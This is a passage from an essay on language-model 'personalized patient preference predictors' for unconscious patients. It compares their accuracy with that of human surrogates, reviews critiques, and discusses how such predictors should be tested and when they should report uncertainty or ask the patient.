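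Variation in patients' wishes doesn't explain all of the surrogates' errors. If patients repeat 80% of their yes-or-no answers, the limits worked out earlier put the best possible accuracy between 80% and 89%. Surrogates with 68% accuracy would fall at least 12 points short.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a predictor that would use surveys to find out what similar patients want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that it would give probabilities. Critics objected that such a forecast ignores the patient's own reasons. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed the P4, a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own data, such as emails, health records or interviews. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of the proposers, also worked on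 the kidney studies and owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

Early tests of related systems have had modest results. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, trained conventional models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. The models predicted whether a person would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, better than the participants' partners. Cheng et al., in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, found that GPT-4 predicted a patient's choices correctly about 70% of the time after seeing some of their other choices. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports that an early P4 prototype at the National University of Singapore reached 86.7% agreement with its users, but the university gives no retest or simple benchmark for comparison.

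Replying to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) cite Park and colleagues' simulations and suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is normalised accuracy, and the simulations matched only 69% of people's actual answers. That is about the same as surrogates' accuracy, although the questions were very different.

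Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the patient's records contain statements about the treatment, the family can read them directly and see when and why the patient made them. If the records contain no such statements, the model falls back on patterns from other people while sounding like the patient. Marchegiani would have software retrieve the patient's own statements for and against the treatment, and leave the weighing to relatives and doctors. This would show ambivalence that a single prediction would hide.

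The dilemma is less convincing for evidence that bears on the decision only indirectly. Park and colleagues' interviews gave a basis for inferring many more answers than the participants stated outright. A model might combine such hints better than a distressed relative could. Whether it does has to be tested, and the result depends on what counts as a correct prediction.

Earp and colleagues agree with Schwan that a P4 should predict the choice that best fits a patient's values, even if the patient would actually have chosen differently. For example, a patient with a morbid fear of needles might have refused an intravenous drug, but Earp and colleagues don't think doctors should withhold it for that reason once the patient is unconscious.

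The test that Earp and colleagues propose would instead score predictions against the choices competent people state when asked about hypothetical treatments. The patient with the phobia would refuse the drip, so a model that predicts the refusal would count as right, and one that correctly infers that the patient would rather recover would count as wrong. Earp and colleagues expect people's choices to match their values in most cases, so the test would still expose a bad predictor. It is less suitable for choosing between two good predictors, whose scores might differ only in cases like this.

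To test a prediction of people's values, researchers would need to discuss the options with them, correct misunderstandings about the prognosis, and ask which fears they would want a doctor to disregard. Researchers could then score the prediction against the answers people give afterwards, and repeat the questions some weeks later to see whether those answers last.

### When to report doubt or ask

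A forecast of 70% can mean that the model has too little information about the person or that the person wavers. Asking the person makes up for the missing information, but if they waver, it produces one more answer from the same distribution. That answer is enough if the aim is to let them decide. To learn their values, it would be more useful to show them their conflicting answers and ask what they think of them.

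A simple score can reward a model for asking the person only when it is unsure. Suppose the model loses 1 point for a wrong choice and 0.1 for asking. It should then choose only when it is more than 90% sure. Of the two equally accurate models in the section on accuracy, one was 99% sure of 60 answers and 50% sure of the other 40, while the other was 79.4% sure of all 100. The first should ask about the 40 answers it is unsure of, for an expected loss of 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 points. The second should ask about all 100 and lose 10 points.

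If people can answer "undecided", a forecast should give that answer a probability too. The extra option makes prediction harder. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option to flip a coin to the kidney choices, the accuracy of a small neural network trained on each person's answers fell from 82% to 76%. But forcing a choice hides people's wish not to choose, so the higher score without the coin flip doesn't make the forced choice a better record of what they think.

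Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient what they want, so they may have to act on an uncertain prediction, and the most likely answer isn't always the best guide. If withholding a wanted treatment is four times as bad as giving an unwanted one, doctors should treat whenever the chance that the patient wanted it is above 20%, because at 20% the expected harms are equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). A model's correct estimate of 30% therefore favors treatment, but a family that saw only its point prediction, "no", would be misled.

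It is better to ask patients before they lose capacity. Some commentators on the P4 suggest using it to draft an advance directive, which the person could then correct and approve. People could also say how they want doctors to handle doubt. Shalowitz and colleagues propose letting patients state in advance whether they would rather rely on a relative or on a statistical prediction.
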